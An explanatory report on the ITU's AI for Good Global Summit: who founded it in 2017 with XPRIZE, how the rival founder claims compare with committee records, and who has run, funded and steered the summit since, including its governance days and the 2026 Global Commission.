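# Who founded and who runs the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit

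## The 2017 launch and the people called its founders

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, runs the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva. The ITU organised the first summit, held from 7 to 9 June 2017, with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions. The summit's stated purpose is to apply AI to poverty, hunger, health and the other goals that UN members have set for 2030.

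Biographies describe at least five people as the summit's founder, co-founder or co-creator, four of them on a single page of the ITU's own website.

### The two hosts

The staff of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, the permanent office of the ITU's standardization sector (ITU-T), first organised the summit. In 2017 Chaesub Lee was the bureau's director and Reinhard Scholl its deputy director. The ITU's 194 member states elect its head, the Secretary-General, who in 2017 was Houlin Zhao. The ITU dates from 1865, and much of its work consists of technical standards, such as the H.264 video compression format, that let one company's equipment work with another's. Member states set up a standards committee for telegraphy and telephony in 1956, and according to Telecom Review (2016), ITU-T succeeded it in 1992.

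XPRIZE, which Peter Diamandis founded, offers large cash prizes for solving hard technical problems. According to XPRIZE, its $10 million prize for private spaceflight led contestants to spend over $100 million on research and development. In February 2016, IBM and XPRIZE announced a $5 million prize for the team that best showed how people can work with AI (Vizard, 2016, *IBM Offers Up $5M Watson Solutions Prize*). XPRIZE became involved with the ITU through this competition, the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, which Amir Banifatemi led.

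The 2030 aims are the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of 17 goals with 169 targets. Frederic Werner, an ITU official, said in an interview for Huawei's *To make AI truly inclusive, don't leave it to the experts* that without the goals, every discussion of what counts as "good" would have to start from scratch.

### Three days in June

The ITU announced the summit on 23 March 2017 in a press release that described it as the first of a yearly series and named seven UN bodies as partners (ITU, 2017). Zhao's formal invitation to member states, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), followed on 20 April and named ten UN partners. By the opening day there were twenty UN partners, along with more than 70 companies and research institutes, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017).

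In the invitation, Zhao wrote that the summit aimed to give governments, companies, researchers and civil society a platform to discuss using AI to improve lives, and to encourage AI projects on particular problems such as hunger or disease. Attendance was free, with priority for ITU members and invited experts. The first day was plenary talks. On the second and third days, participants split into sixteen "breakthrough" groups on subjects from ending hunger to the future of work, and a rapporteur from each group presented its proposals to all the participants. The agenda also included ethics and safety.

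At the close, Zhao put attendance at more than 470 speakers and participants. ITU's official report, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists over 500, a third of them women, plus 5,000 webcast connections and more than 45 journalists. The sponsors were the Kay Family Foundation, a company listed as Wiki Omni Word4App, and the accounting firm PwC.

Stephen Ibaraki, a Canadian technology investor, opened the summit and moderated the welcome session. ITU's transcript, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists the speakers in order: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, by video; Zhao; Diamandis, also by video; and Marcus Shingles, chief executive of XPRIZE. Shingles argued that individuals with cheap computing power, more than governments or industry, would solve the SDGs. Zhao said Guterres had phoned in February, talked for about 40 minutes and asked for briefings on AI. According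 to Zhao, Guterres was considering an advisory committee on AI but wanted to wait for the summit's results before starting it, and he regarded the meeting as a UN event, not merely an ITU one.

Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit*, which covered that day, names the ITU and XPRIZE as the organisers but does not identify any individual as the summit's founder.

### Committing an institution, and doing the work

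"Founder" can mean at least three things here: the person who had the idea, the person who committed an institution to it, or the person who organised it. For this summit, these were mostly different people.

Commitment is the easiest to assign. Zhao committed the ITU's name, headquarters and membership to the event. He signed the invitation, took part in a discussion of AI among the heads of UN agencies in March 2017, and by his own account asked Guterres several times for the video message. Shingles did the same for XPRIZE, whose staff under Yvonne Cooper produced the exhibits and much of what visitors saw in the halls. At the close he promised further work and said the foundation had money to invest in it. Lee contributed the bureau he directed, which did the ITU's share of the work. He also sat on two of the panels listed in the programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), and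 spoke for the summit again in an ITU announcement of the 2018 edition. The summit would not have happened without these three, but none of them is called a founder in the biographies discussed below.

The best evidence of who organised the summit is the ITU's committee lists. The ITU published them to tell people who was in charge of what, at a time when nobody had much to gain from the answer. ITU's *Steering Committee* lists three people for 2017: Banifatemi, Scholl and Ibaraki. A separate ITU page names Ibaraki as chairman of that year's outreach committee. For the following year, ITU's *Committees* adds a programme committee whose members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. The five people whose biographies give them a founder's title were placed as follows.

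| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Amir Banifatemi (XPRIZE) | Steering | Steering, programme |
| Reinhard Scholl (ITU) | Steering, outreach | Steering, programme |
| Stephen Ibaraki (REDDS Capital) | Steering, outreach (chairman) | Programme, outreach |
| Frederic Werner (ITU) | Not on the steering or outreach list | Steering, outreach |
| Neil Sahota (IBM) | Outreach | Outreach |

The closing remarks agree with the lists. In the transcript (ITU, 2017), Shingles first thanked Zhao for hosting. He then thanked Scholl, Ibaraki and Banifatemi for their work on the event, calling Scholl instrumental and Banifatemi critical in pulling it together, before turning to his own staff. A few minutes later, Zhao singled out Banifatemi and Ibaraki from the committees and then thanked ITU staff as a group, which would have included Scholl. Neither speaker mentioned Werner or Sahota.

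Three people organised the first summit, one from each host and one from outside both. Scholl was also the contact on Zhao's invitation and later managed the summit for years.

Banifatemi began his career at the European Space Agency and held executive posts at Airbus and in the European Commission's information society division, according to the OECD's *Amir Banifatemi*. He managed two venture capital funds while leading the AI XPRIZE. He later became XPRIZE's chief innovation and growth officer and is now chief responsible AI officer at Cognizant, an IT services company. He was on the steering committee because XPRIZE was co-organising the event and he ran its AI work.

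Ibaraki had no such institutional reason to be there, but he brought many contacts. He chairs REDDS Capital, a venture capital firm, and is a past president of the Canadian Information Processing Society. His biography on the summit's 2017 website, ITU's *Stephen Ibaraki*, lists posts in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the engineers' body IEEE, the International Federation for Information Processing and a conference called Digital Africa. The official report lists all four among the five partners that carried the webcast. Ibaraki also belonged to an AI think tank founded by the first keynote speaker, Audi's chief executive Rupert Stadler, whom he introduced on stage. These connections suggest that Ibaraki, as outreach chairman, did some of the recruiting, but they don't prove who recruited whom. He has since served as a judge in the summit's competition for start-ups.

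### Two origin stories

That leaves the idea, and here there are two accounts, each from a claimant's own side.

The first version is on the web page *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, published by AI Commons, an initiative that Banifatemi co-founded. According to the page, XPRIZE designed its AI prize in 2015, and a meeting between leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU formed the foundation of the summit in early 2016. The passage is unsigned, but the writer claims to have chaired the summit's design and programming over the years, which points to Banifatemi. The writer also looks back on five years of the event, which would date the text to about 2021 or 2022. The writer thanks Scholl, Werner, Lee, Diamandis and others by name, but not Ibaraki.

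The second is Dave O'Leary's June 2017 article for IT World Canada, *The summit of AI for social good*. O'Leary starts with Ibaraki, who raised AI in a UN review in July 2015 and arranged a briefing for the technology heads of UN agencies that October. In May 2016, Ibaraki met the ITU to discuss AI and the SDGs. "Later", seeing how the AI XPRIZE and the ITU could help each other, he introduced the AI XPRIZE to the ITU. O'Leary credits Shingles, Zhao and Lee with leadership, and doesn't mention Banifatemi or Scholl.

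O'Leary was a business associate of Ibaraki's, not a disinterested reporter. A note under his article identifies him as a founding managing partner of Ibaraki's firm, REDDS Venture Investment Partners, but the article itself doesn't mention the connection. Ibaraki also wrote for IT World Canada, and O'Leary calls him "our own Stephen Ibaraki". O'Leary's figures were also more generous than the ITU's. He described the summit as "touching 300 plus million" people, while the ITU claimed media coverage that reached 100 million.

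The two accounts clash on the order of events. If the leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU had already met in early 2016, Ibaraki could hardly have brought the two organisations together after May. (He might still have introduced the competition's staff to an institution their bosses already knew, and O'Leary's wording just about allows that.)

In an article written shortly before the ITU's standardization assembly of October 2016, XPRIZE reported that it had signed a partnership agreement with the ITU "last month", so in September at the latest. The agreement concerned the prize, for which the ITU would propose judges and help with datasets, test environments and mentors. XPRIZE did not mention a summit, but it recommended a series of ITU talks on AI, with Ibaraki as moderator.

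The first of those talks took place at the assembly in Hammamet, Tunisia, on 26 October. The speakers included Sahota and Thomas Wiegand, a German video-coding researcher who later joined the programme committee; ITU (2016) has the full list. According to XPRIZE's *A.I. Standards* (2016), the panel ended with an announcement that the ITU and XPRIZE would co-host a two-day event on AI for social good the following summer. This is the earliest dated mention of the summit found so far.

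This chronology fits O'Leary's version reasonably well, with a first meeting in May, an introduction over the summer and a signature by September. It also fits the other version if months passed between the leaders' meeting and the signing, which could easily happen with a UN agency. Russell, for example, told the closing session that he had once needed two years to negotiate a zero-dollar contract with the nuclear test-ban organisation. A second page on the same site, AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit*, places the decision to hold a gathering within the XPRIZE and ITU partnership. If "partnership" means the signed agreement, the decision was made in autumn 2016 rather than early that year.

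No ITU account from the time seems to say who founded the summit. The March press release, the April invitation and the summit report all present the two hosts as joint organisers, without saying who approached whom. The closest thing to an official preview is *AI for social good* (2017), an issue of ITU News magazine published before the summit. In the editorial, Zhao writes that the ITU is holding the event because AI's effects are too wide for specialists alone to discuss. The issue also contains articles by Ibaraki, Sahota, Werner and Banifatemi. Its contents page lists Ibaraki as a managing partner of REDDS, Sahota as working in business development for IBM Watson, Werner as a senior communication officer and Banifatemi as AI lead at XPRIZE, and describes none of them as a founder. Two years later, ITU published a piece by XPRIZE staff which says that the two organisations "came together"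 to create the summit, but does not name the people involved.

Neither account includes anyone proposing a summit, and that gap matters more than the dates. O'Leary credits Ibaraki with an introduction, and the AI Commons author credits a meeting of leaders. Either could be true without establishing whose idea the conference was, which remains an open question. O'Leary's sequence is perhaps the likelier of the two, since he wrote within about a year of the events and the signed agreement fits it, but it rests on the word of a business partner.

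### What the biographies claim

Conference biographies are usually supplied by the person they describe or by that person's office, and hosts seldom check them, so a title such as "cofounder" is evidence of what people claim, or are content to let others claim for them. For example, the sentence saying that Sahota "cofounded the UN's AI for Good Initiative" appears in Stanford Law School's *Neil Sahota* and, apart from a grammatical slip, in the same words on the ITU's website.

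Ibaraki's claim is the oldest and the largest. His 2017 biography on the ITU's site calls him "Founder AI for Good Global Summit", and O'Leary used the same title that June. A longer profile, which gives its creation date as 13 November 2023, calls him "Founder of UN ITU, AI FOR GOOD". It appears on the ITU's *AI for Good Brain Trust* page, which lists advisers who help to find and shape sessions. In 2026, the same page said that Banifatemi "co-founded the AI for Good movement" and helped establish the summit, that Werner was "a co-creator" of the summit, and that Sahota was a co-founder of the initiative. The ITU has evidently not tried to reconcile these descriptions.

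Falling Walls' *Amir Banifatemi*, an undated profile from his years at XPRIZE, calls him "co-founder and curator" of the summit. The OECD's profile of him does not call him a founder. IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl* calls Scholl "a co-founder of AI for Good". The profile dates from about 2024, since it lists him as that year's programme chair.

Werner's title has varied the most. The undated contributor note in TechTarget's *Fred Werner* describes him as "instrumental in the creation" of the summit. GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025) calls him "co-founder of the AI for Good Summit", while its *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026) calls him co-creator. When Huawei's interviewer asked him how AI for Good came about, he talked about the SDGs and did not name anyone.

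Going by the committee lists, "co-founder" is a fair description of Banifatemi, Scholl and Ibaraki, provided it means that they organised the first summit. Calling Ibaraki the "founder" is not accurate, because he shared the steering committee with two others, and their institutions, not his, were behind it. He may well have made the introduction that led to the summit, but even that would make him one of several founders.

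There is little evidence that Werner founded the first summit, but much more that he helped build the series that followed. Whether he counts as a founder therefore depends on whether one thinks a single event or a series began in 2017. He is on neither of the 2017 lists, and he joined the steering committee only for the second edition. But he worked in ITU communications in 2017, wrote for the preview issue, and is thanked on the AI Commons page, so he may have done a good deal that the lists don't show.

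Sahota's claim may come from a heading. The 2017 outreach page lists four people under "Founders and Deputy Chairmen": Sahota, Scholl, Frits Bussemaker of the IT executives' network CIONET, and Elim Kay, who was both a REDDS partner and the head of the Kay Family Foundation, one of the sponsors. Bussemaker's biography on the Brain Trust page describes him as a founding member and vice-chair of the outreach committee, so the heading may mean that the four founded that committee, not the summit. Sahota was involved early and spoke at both the Tunisian panel and the summit, but nothing from 2016 or 2017 shows that he decided there should be a summit or ran it.

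XPRIZE, as an institution, has a better claim than most to being a founder of the summit. XPRIZE's *Why We're All Talking About 'AI For Good'* calls the foundation a founding partner of the ITU's summit, which is accurate and may even understate its role. XPRIZE's *AI & Data For The Benefit of Humanity* goes further and describes the summit as an XPRIZE event "in partnership with" the ITU. The ITU soon reversed those roles. *AI for Good Global Summit 2018*, its page for the second edition in May 2018, names the ITU as the sole organiser and lists XPRIZE first among the partners, which include the ACM and more than thirty UN bodies.

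## Who has run the summit since 2018

The ITU's Secretary-General hosts the summit and reports on it to member states, while staff in the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau manage it. The Swiss government co-convenes the summit, and more than fifty UN agencies are partners. Outside advisers and sponsors also contribute, but no published document gives any of these groups control over the whole event.

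### Zhao and Bogdan-Martin as hosts

Houlin Zhao hosted the summit until the end of 2022. ITU's member states re-elected him unopposed in November 2018, with 176 of 178 ballots, according to Satellite Markets' *ITU Re-elects Zhao as Director-General* (2018). In 2017 he had presented the summit mainly as a place for discussion, but a year later he wanted projects. In ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for 'good' focus of Global Summit* (2018), he said the first edition had started a global dialogue and the "action-oriented" second one would identify practical uses of AI. On the second day of the 2018 summit, teams showed what AI could do in areas such as health care and mapping poverty from satellite images. On the third, participants judged whether the proposals were feasible, could be scaled up and addressed global problems.

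The pandemic forced the summit online in March 2020, during Zhao's second term, and by the time he left it had become a year-round programme. The staff ran hundreds of virtual sessions under the motto "All Year, Always Online". In 2022 they launched the Neural Network, a free website that matches members with one another and holds the recordings made since 2017.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, his successor, worked on telecommunications policy at the US Department of Commerce before joining the ITU in the 1990s. She ran its development bureau from 2019 to 2022. Member states elected her in Bucharest on 29 September 2022, with 139 votes to 25 for Rashid Ismailov of Russia, according to ITU results. She took office on 1 January 2023. The Bucharest conference also produced Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications, which the ITU now cites as its guide for AI for Good.

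Under Bogdan-Martin the summit has focused more on governance and training. The ITU added a policy day in 2024, and later a coalition of organisations that offer free AI courses, with the musician will.i.am as its ambassador. It has also held regional events in India and Africa. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) quotes her as saying at the close of the 2026 edition that AI governance, innovation and digital development "are not separate challenges". Zhao talked mostly about finding uses for AI. Bogdan-Martin talks about that too, but she also presents the summit as a place where governments cooperate.

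It is hard to say how much of this was her doing. Generative AI became widely used at about the time she took office, and ministers would probably have wanted a forum on AI whoever was in charge.

Member states re-elected Bogdan-Martin for a second four-year term on 12 November 2026, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reported that day. She had no opponent and received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* gives the same count. She should therefore remain the summit's host until the end of 2030.

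The United States had nominated Bogdan-Martin a year before the vote. Her platform for member states, *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (Bogdan-Martin, 2025), was mostly about connecting people to the internet, so the vote was not a judgment on the summit. She listed AI for Good among her successes and claimed to have made it the world's leading platform of its kind. Her plans for the second term do not mention it by name, but they include leading "global dialogues on AI and frontier technologies".

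### From Scholl to Werner

Reinhard Scholl, the bureau's deputy director in 2017, was managing director of AI for Good from 2017 to 2023 and programme chair of the 2024 summit. These dates come from the IVECF profile alone, though his place on the first two steering committees fits them. Scholl may still be involved, since the team listed on ITU's *About us* page includes a consultant who once held his post as deputy to the bureau's director.

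Frederic Werner, who joined the steering committee for the second edition, now holds the senior staff position. He is chief of the ITU's Strategic Engagement Department and, according to his biography, "Chief of Strategy and Operations for AI for Good". Before joining the ITU he was communications and programme director at ETIS in Brussels, where he set up a network of chief information officers and cybersecurity leaders. His background is in communications and business, whereas Scholl has a doctorate in physics and came from Siemens and a European standards institute.

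Werner's department is part of the standardization bureau, which started the summit and still runs it, though the summit has changed managers. The staff handle partnerships, logistics, marketing, the online community and the robotics programme. Ayda Dabiri, who looks after the online community, has worked on AI for Good since 2017.

Werner is responsible for strategy and operations, according to his biography, but it does not state whether he, the bureau's director or Bogdan-Martin makes the final decisions on the programme. There is no sign that the Brain Trust's advisers can overrule the staff.

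### Werner's public views

Werner speaks for the summit more often than anyone except Bogdan-Martin. In July 2025, he told GZERO Media that "AI is too important to be left to the experts." He said that 2.6 billion people were still offline, and that the point of connecting them was to enable local solutions to local problems.

In February 2026 Werner gave an interview in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit. *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, an article by Cartwright on the ITU's own site, reports him as saying that governments had concentrated on existential risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit, then on investment and competitiveness at the meetings in Korea and France, and were now turning to practical impact. He said AI for Good had tried to hold steady while the "pendulum" swung. He compared AI with mobile money in Kenya, which spread without decades of investment in conventional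 banking. He added that powerful tools would not be enough without skills, standards and safeguards.

He returned to the subject at the summit that July. He told GZERO Media that optimism about AI was growing in many developing countries, while scepticism was rising in Europe and North America. He favoured small systems, such as edge AI, which runs on a local device instead of in a data centre. He said these could bring translation, health care and disaster warnings to places without much infrastructure, if somebody paid for local-language data and training. "Where you look is where you go," he said, urging governments and companies to invest in useful applications instead of looking only at the risks.

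Werner discussed the risks alongside the opportunities in a September interview, GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026). But he thinks it is better to focus on applications, and because he is in charge of the summit's strategy, that probably affects the programme. Both July interviews were produced in partnership with Microsoft, which also sponsors the summit.

### XPRIZE leaves and Switzerland arrives

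Each edition's press material names the organisers in a standard sentence, and comparing these sentences gives rough dates for two changes.

XPRIZE, a joint organiser in 2017, was only a partner by the time the second edition opened on 15 May 2018. In that day's ITU release, Anousheh Ansari, who chaired the management of XPRIZE's board, said that XPRIZE "co-organized the first summit". The change therefore came between June 2017 and May 2018. By July 2025 the description of who runs the summit no longer mentioned XPRIZE. Neither organisation seems to have explained the change publicly. Presumably XPRIZE joined because of its AI competition and had less reason to stay once the summit had become the ITU's own event. Another version of the ITU's *About us* page still traces the "spark" of AI for Good to the ITU's collaboration with the competition.

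The 2018 sentence does not mention Switzerland, but ITU's closing release for the 2025 edition describes the summit as "co-convened with the federal government of Switzerland" (ITU, 2025). The Swiss government therefore became a co-convener sometime between those two editions.

The role of a co-convener is less clear, and the ITU has not published a definition. Switzerland's only measurable contribution is money. Its foreign ministry gave 260,000 Swiss francs (CHF) to the 2025 summit, the largest single payment from any contributor. There is no evidence that the ministry chooses speakers or approves the programme, though as host country, funder and named co-convener, Switzerland could presumably tell the organisers what it wants.

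The UN partners have grown from twenty at the first summit to more than fifty. The World Health Organization is a partner in the initiative on AI for health, and three UN food agencies lead the one on food systems with the ITU. UN partners also helped organise the 2025 policy dialogue. But the *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), which Bogdan-Martin submitted to a working group of the ITU's council, describes the platform as "led by ITU and supported by" the other agencies.

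### From a meeting to a trade fair

The summit has outgrown the ITU's headquarters and now takes place in part of Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre. For the 2026 summit, the ITU advertised a 20,000-square-metre exhibition with more than 200 demonstrations, including humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and brain-computer interfaces.

The growth is real, but the published figures do not all count the same thing.

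| Date | Figure | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Over 500 | Participants at the first summit, not counting 5,000 webcast connections |
| July 2025 | Over 11,000 | People at Palexpo for the summit and another ITU conference, not counting online participants |
| December 2025 | Over 43,000 | Members of the Neural Network website |
| 2026 | Over 55,000 | Members of the AI for Good "network and community" |
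| July 2026 | Over 12,000 | Participants in the summit and another ITU conference |

The other conference was the WSIS+20 High-Level Event in 2025, part of a separate UN process called the World Summit on the Information Society, and the WSIS Forum in 2026. The ITU does not give a separate attendance figure for AI for Good in its closing releases, so dividing 11,000 by 500 would overstate the summit's growth by an unknown amount. It is also unclear from the 2026 release whether the total includes people online. The two membership figures do not measure attendance, since people can join the free website without going to Geneva.

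ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) calls the 2026 summit the seventh, although a yearly series that began in 2017 would have reached its tenth. The ITU presumably does not count 2020 to 2022, when the programme was online.

### What the sponsors pay

The 2018 summit had six sponsors, including Saudi Arabia, PwC and the Kay Family Foundation. The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists every cash payment. Those marked for the 2025 summit add up to about CHF 2.6 million, roughly half of all the sponsorship money the ITU received that year. Three related payments would bring the total to about CHF 2.8 million: a South Korean ministry's "Golden Sponsorship", a workshop sponsored by China Mobile and a lunch sponsored by Huawei.

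After the Swiss foreign ministry, the law firm DLA Piper contributed the most, CHF 250,000. China Mobile gave 221,000 if the workshop is included. China Telecom and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates gave 187,500 each, and Microsoft gave 180,000. Governments other than Switzerland's paid very little towards the summit itself; France, for example, gave 3,000.

By the ITU's country labels, Chinese contributors gave about CHF 760,000 and American contributors about CHF 740,000, not counting the workshop. The labels are rough, since they put Lenovo under the United States and Amazon Web Services under Luxembourg. Still, no single country's companies paid for most of the event, and each sponsor gave less than a tenth of this money.

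In return, sponsors get visibility and contacts. On the team page, the partnerships manager invites companies that want to "be seen supporting" the platform to discuss sponsorship, and mentions networking and a chance to show off their talent. China Mobile's payment suggests that a sponsor can also buy a session. The list of payments leaves out the summit's total cost and support in kind, such as equipment or staff time, so it doesn't show how much the ITU depends on sponsors. It also doesn't record what each sponsor was promised. The list cannot settle critics' accusation that the summit gives companies too much influence.

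### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU set up the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. It has 44 founding members, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) also names Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere.

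Microsoft and Amazon Web Services sponsored the 2025 summit. Salesforce and Nvidia are not on that year's list of sponsors, so members evidently did not have to pay for the summit.

The Commission's *Strategic Overview* says it will look for practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. It is also meant to consider how societies should respond when AI has harmful effects, and the effects of a few companies holding most of the computing power and data. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page groups the work under trust, access and impact. The members meet once a year, at the summit, and issue "calls to action". The Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years to promote internet access.

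The first meeting was on 8 July 2026, during the summit. Kagame told the members that the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and that their agreements had to lead to practical results, according to his website. Axios doubted that such a mixed group could agree on concrete goals when governments disagree so widely about regulation. It thought the Commission might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access.

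The Commission has no stated authority over the summit. Its published documents do not empower it to choose speakers, approve the programme or supervise the staff, and its calls to action are not binding. If anything, the ITU has influence over the Commission. According to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*, Bogdan-Martin is its "Permanent Vice-Chair", while Kagame and Benioff serve only "an initial term". The ITU also provides the secretariat and helped choose the members. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, says in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) that the ITU invited its minister to join. The members could still influence the summit informally, because an organiser is unlikely to ignore a request from a president or the head of a sponsoring company.

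The day after the first meeting, more than 45 civil society organisations, academics and other experts published an open letter asking for strong representation on the Commission. They argued in ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation in the AI for Good* (2026) that governments and companies should not shape AI governance alone. The Commission says on its website that more members will join, but not who they will be or who will choose them.

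## How the summit has treated governance, safety and catastrophic risk

Neither the summit nor the new Commission can make binding rules on AI. The summit has responded to AI's risks by giving speakers a platform since 2017, gathering officials for policy talks since 2024, and helping to start work on technical standards, most visibly on deepfakes.

The ITU's member states negotiate treaties, for example on the use of radio frequencies, at conferences separate from the summit. The ITU's technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

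### What the ITU's mandate allows

The ITU's mandate on AI comes mainly from Resolution 214, its first on the subject. The resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), focuses narrowly on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", which mainly means using AI to run networks better and building networks that AI can run on. Member states also told the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, and gave the AI for Good platform as an example. The resolution mentions "opportunities and challenges" but does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance".

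USCIB, a US business association, had been wary of the ITU taking on AI at all because badly scoped policies could stifle innovation, but it supported a role limited to telecommunications.

A policy day fits a generous reading of this mandate, since member states asked the ITU to share information and advice with developing countries, and a meeting of regulators does that. Writing safety rules for AI companies would be much harder to justify. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that a later resolution, proposed by Egypt and adopted at the ITU's 2025 development conference, concerns technical assistance and training.

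In 2026 the United States tried to narrow the mandate further. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly in September and announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", as Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported. The American proposal for the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha that November would have put the new term into Resolution 214 and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski's opinion article in CircleID, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, describes this proposal and five rival ones that he calls modest, from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Vietnam jointly. He also notes that the 2022 resolution grew out of a proposal by the United States and Canada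 and another from Europe.

The conference closed on 27 November. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, and 158 of the 179 states present signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, so the outcome of the American amendment is uncertain. The agreement on standards doesn't show whether the amendment passed, because engineers could keep writing AI standards under a ban on governance work, although such a ban would make the summit's policy day much harder to keep.

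### AI Governance Day

The ITU held the first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before the main summit. Bogdan-Martin said in her address *AI Governance Day* (2024) that the development goals had guided the platform for seven years. She had now added a "much sharper, stronger focus on governance" because the risks of AI, more than the benefits, "keep us all awake at night". The General Assembly had also just adopted a resolution on AI, and generative AI had made ministers nervous.

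She also said that 85 per cent of the ITU's members had no AI regulations or policies. This slightly overstates the finding. In her foreword to the ITU's report on the event, *AI Governance Day* (2024), the figure covers only the states that answered a survey, and she does not say how many did.

Before the event, ITU (2024) said it expected ministers and regulators from more than 70 governments, nearly half of them from developing countries. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, moderated. About 200 people spent the morning in a closed session under the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who said it. They sat at twenty tables of ten, each with a mix of officials, UN staff, company representatives and academics, and wrote down useful ideas on cards. The organisers collected about 150 cards and worked them into the report.

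Bogdan-Martin calls this session invitation-only in her foreword, but according to the report's description of the format, people who had bought a "Leaders Pass" could also attend alongside ministers.

The ITU streamed the afternoon to the public. In one session, officials from the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea set out their approaches to AI. The heads of several UN agencies followed.

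The report's most important finding is what it calls the "AI governance paradox". People often complain that law lags behind technology, and the report adds that technology also lags behind law, because regulators lack the tools to monitor, check and control AI systems. A rule against dangerous model behaviour means little if nobody can test for that behaviour. The report therefore looks closely at "compute governance", which means regulating the computing power used for AI, since computing power is easier to measure than data or algorithms.

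The recommendations were more general. Bogdan-Martin drew three from the morning: develop technical standards, put human rights and inclusion at the centre, and train people in countries with little AI capacity. Namibia's information minister, Emma Theofelus, suggested borrowing from the regulation of cars and medicines. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a news account, adds that participants wanted countries' rules to work together and richer countries to share resources. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that governments should not wait for treaties. None of the proposals in that account has a deadline or a responsible body, so it would be hard to tell later whether anyone had carried them out.

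### The 2025 dialogue and the standards day

The ITU held the policy day again on 10 July 2025, as the AI Governance Dialogue. ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists the planned subjects as policy innovation, best practices, regulatory experiments and risk management. Bogdan-Martin said she wanted all countries at the table to compare how they were dealing with the risks. The next day was given to an International AI Standards Exchange, so governance or standards was the main theme on two of the summit's four days, though the programme also included an exhibition, a start-up contest and a film festival.

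Setting standards is the one response to risk for which the ITU has both the staff and a clear mandate. During the 2024 summit, it announced a collaboration with ISO and IEC, the two other big international standards bodies, on watermarking, deepfake detection and ways to show where a picture or recording came from. A watermark is a signal in a file that marks it as made by AI. If companies use the same kind, a platform or newsroom can check for it without knowing which company's model made the file.

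By July 2025 the ITU had published more than 150 AI-related standards and was working on over 100 more. "AI-related" is a broad label, and the total doesn't show how many of the standards deal with safety.

It would be much harder to write a standard against loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A standard needs something that engineers can measure the same way everywhere. They can test whether a file carries a watermark, but according to the report's account of the governance paradox, they often cannot yet test whether an AI system complies with a rule. Standards could spread good safety tests once researchers have them, but a standards body is not well placed to invent them.

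### The Global Dialogue next door

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Resolution 79/325, after negotiations between governments. The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo in Geneva, where the summit also opened on the 7th, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026).

Co-chairs lead the Dialogue. The ITU does not run it but shares the secretariat with UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office. Holding it in Geneva was practical because ministers, companies and UN staff were already coming for the summit, and journalists needed only one accreditation for both. Unlike AI for Good, the Dialogue has a mandate from the General Assembly, but neither makes binding rules. The Dialogue's task is to let governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned.

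In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel to assess the effects and risks of AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). The panel prepared a preliminary report for the Dialogue. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years about catastrophic risk. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio says that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set the speed and direction of AI development. His comment was a contribution to the Dialogue and should not count as evidence of what the summit included in its own programme.

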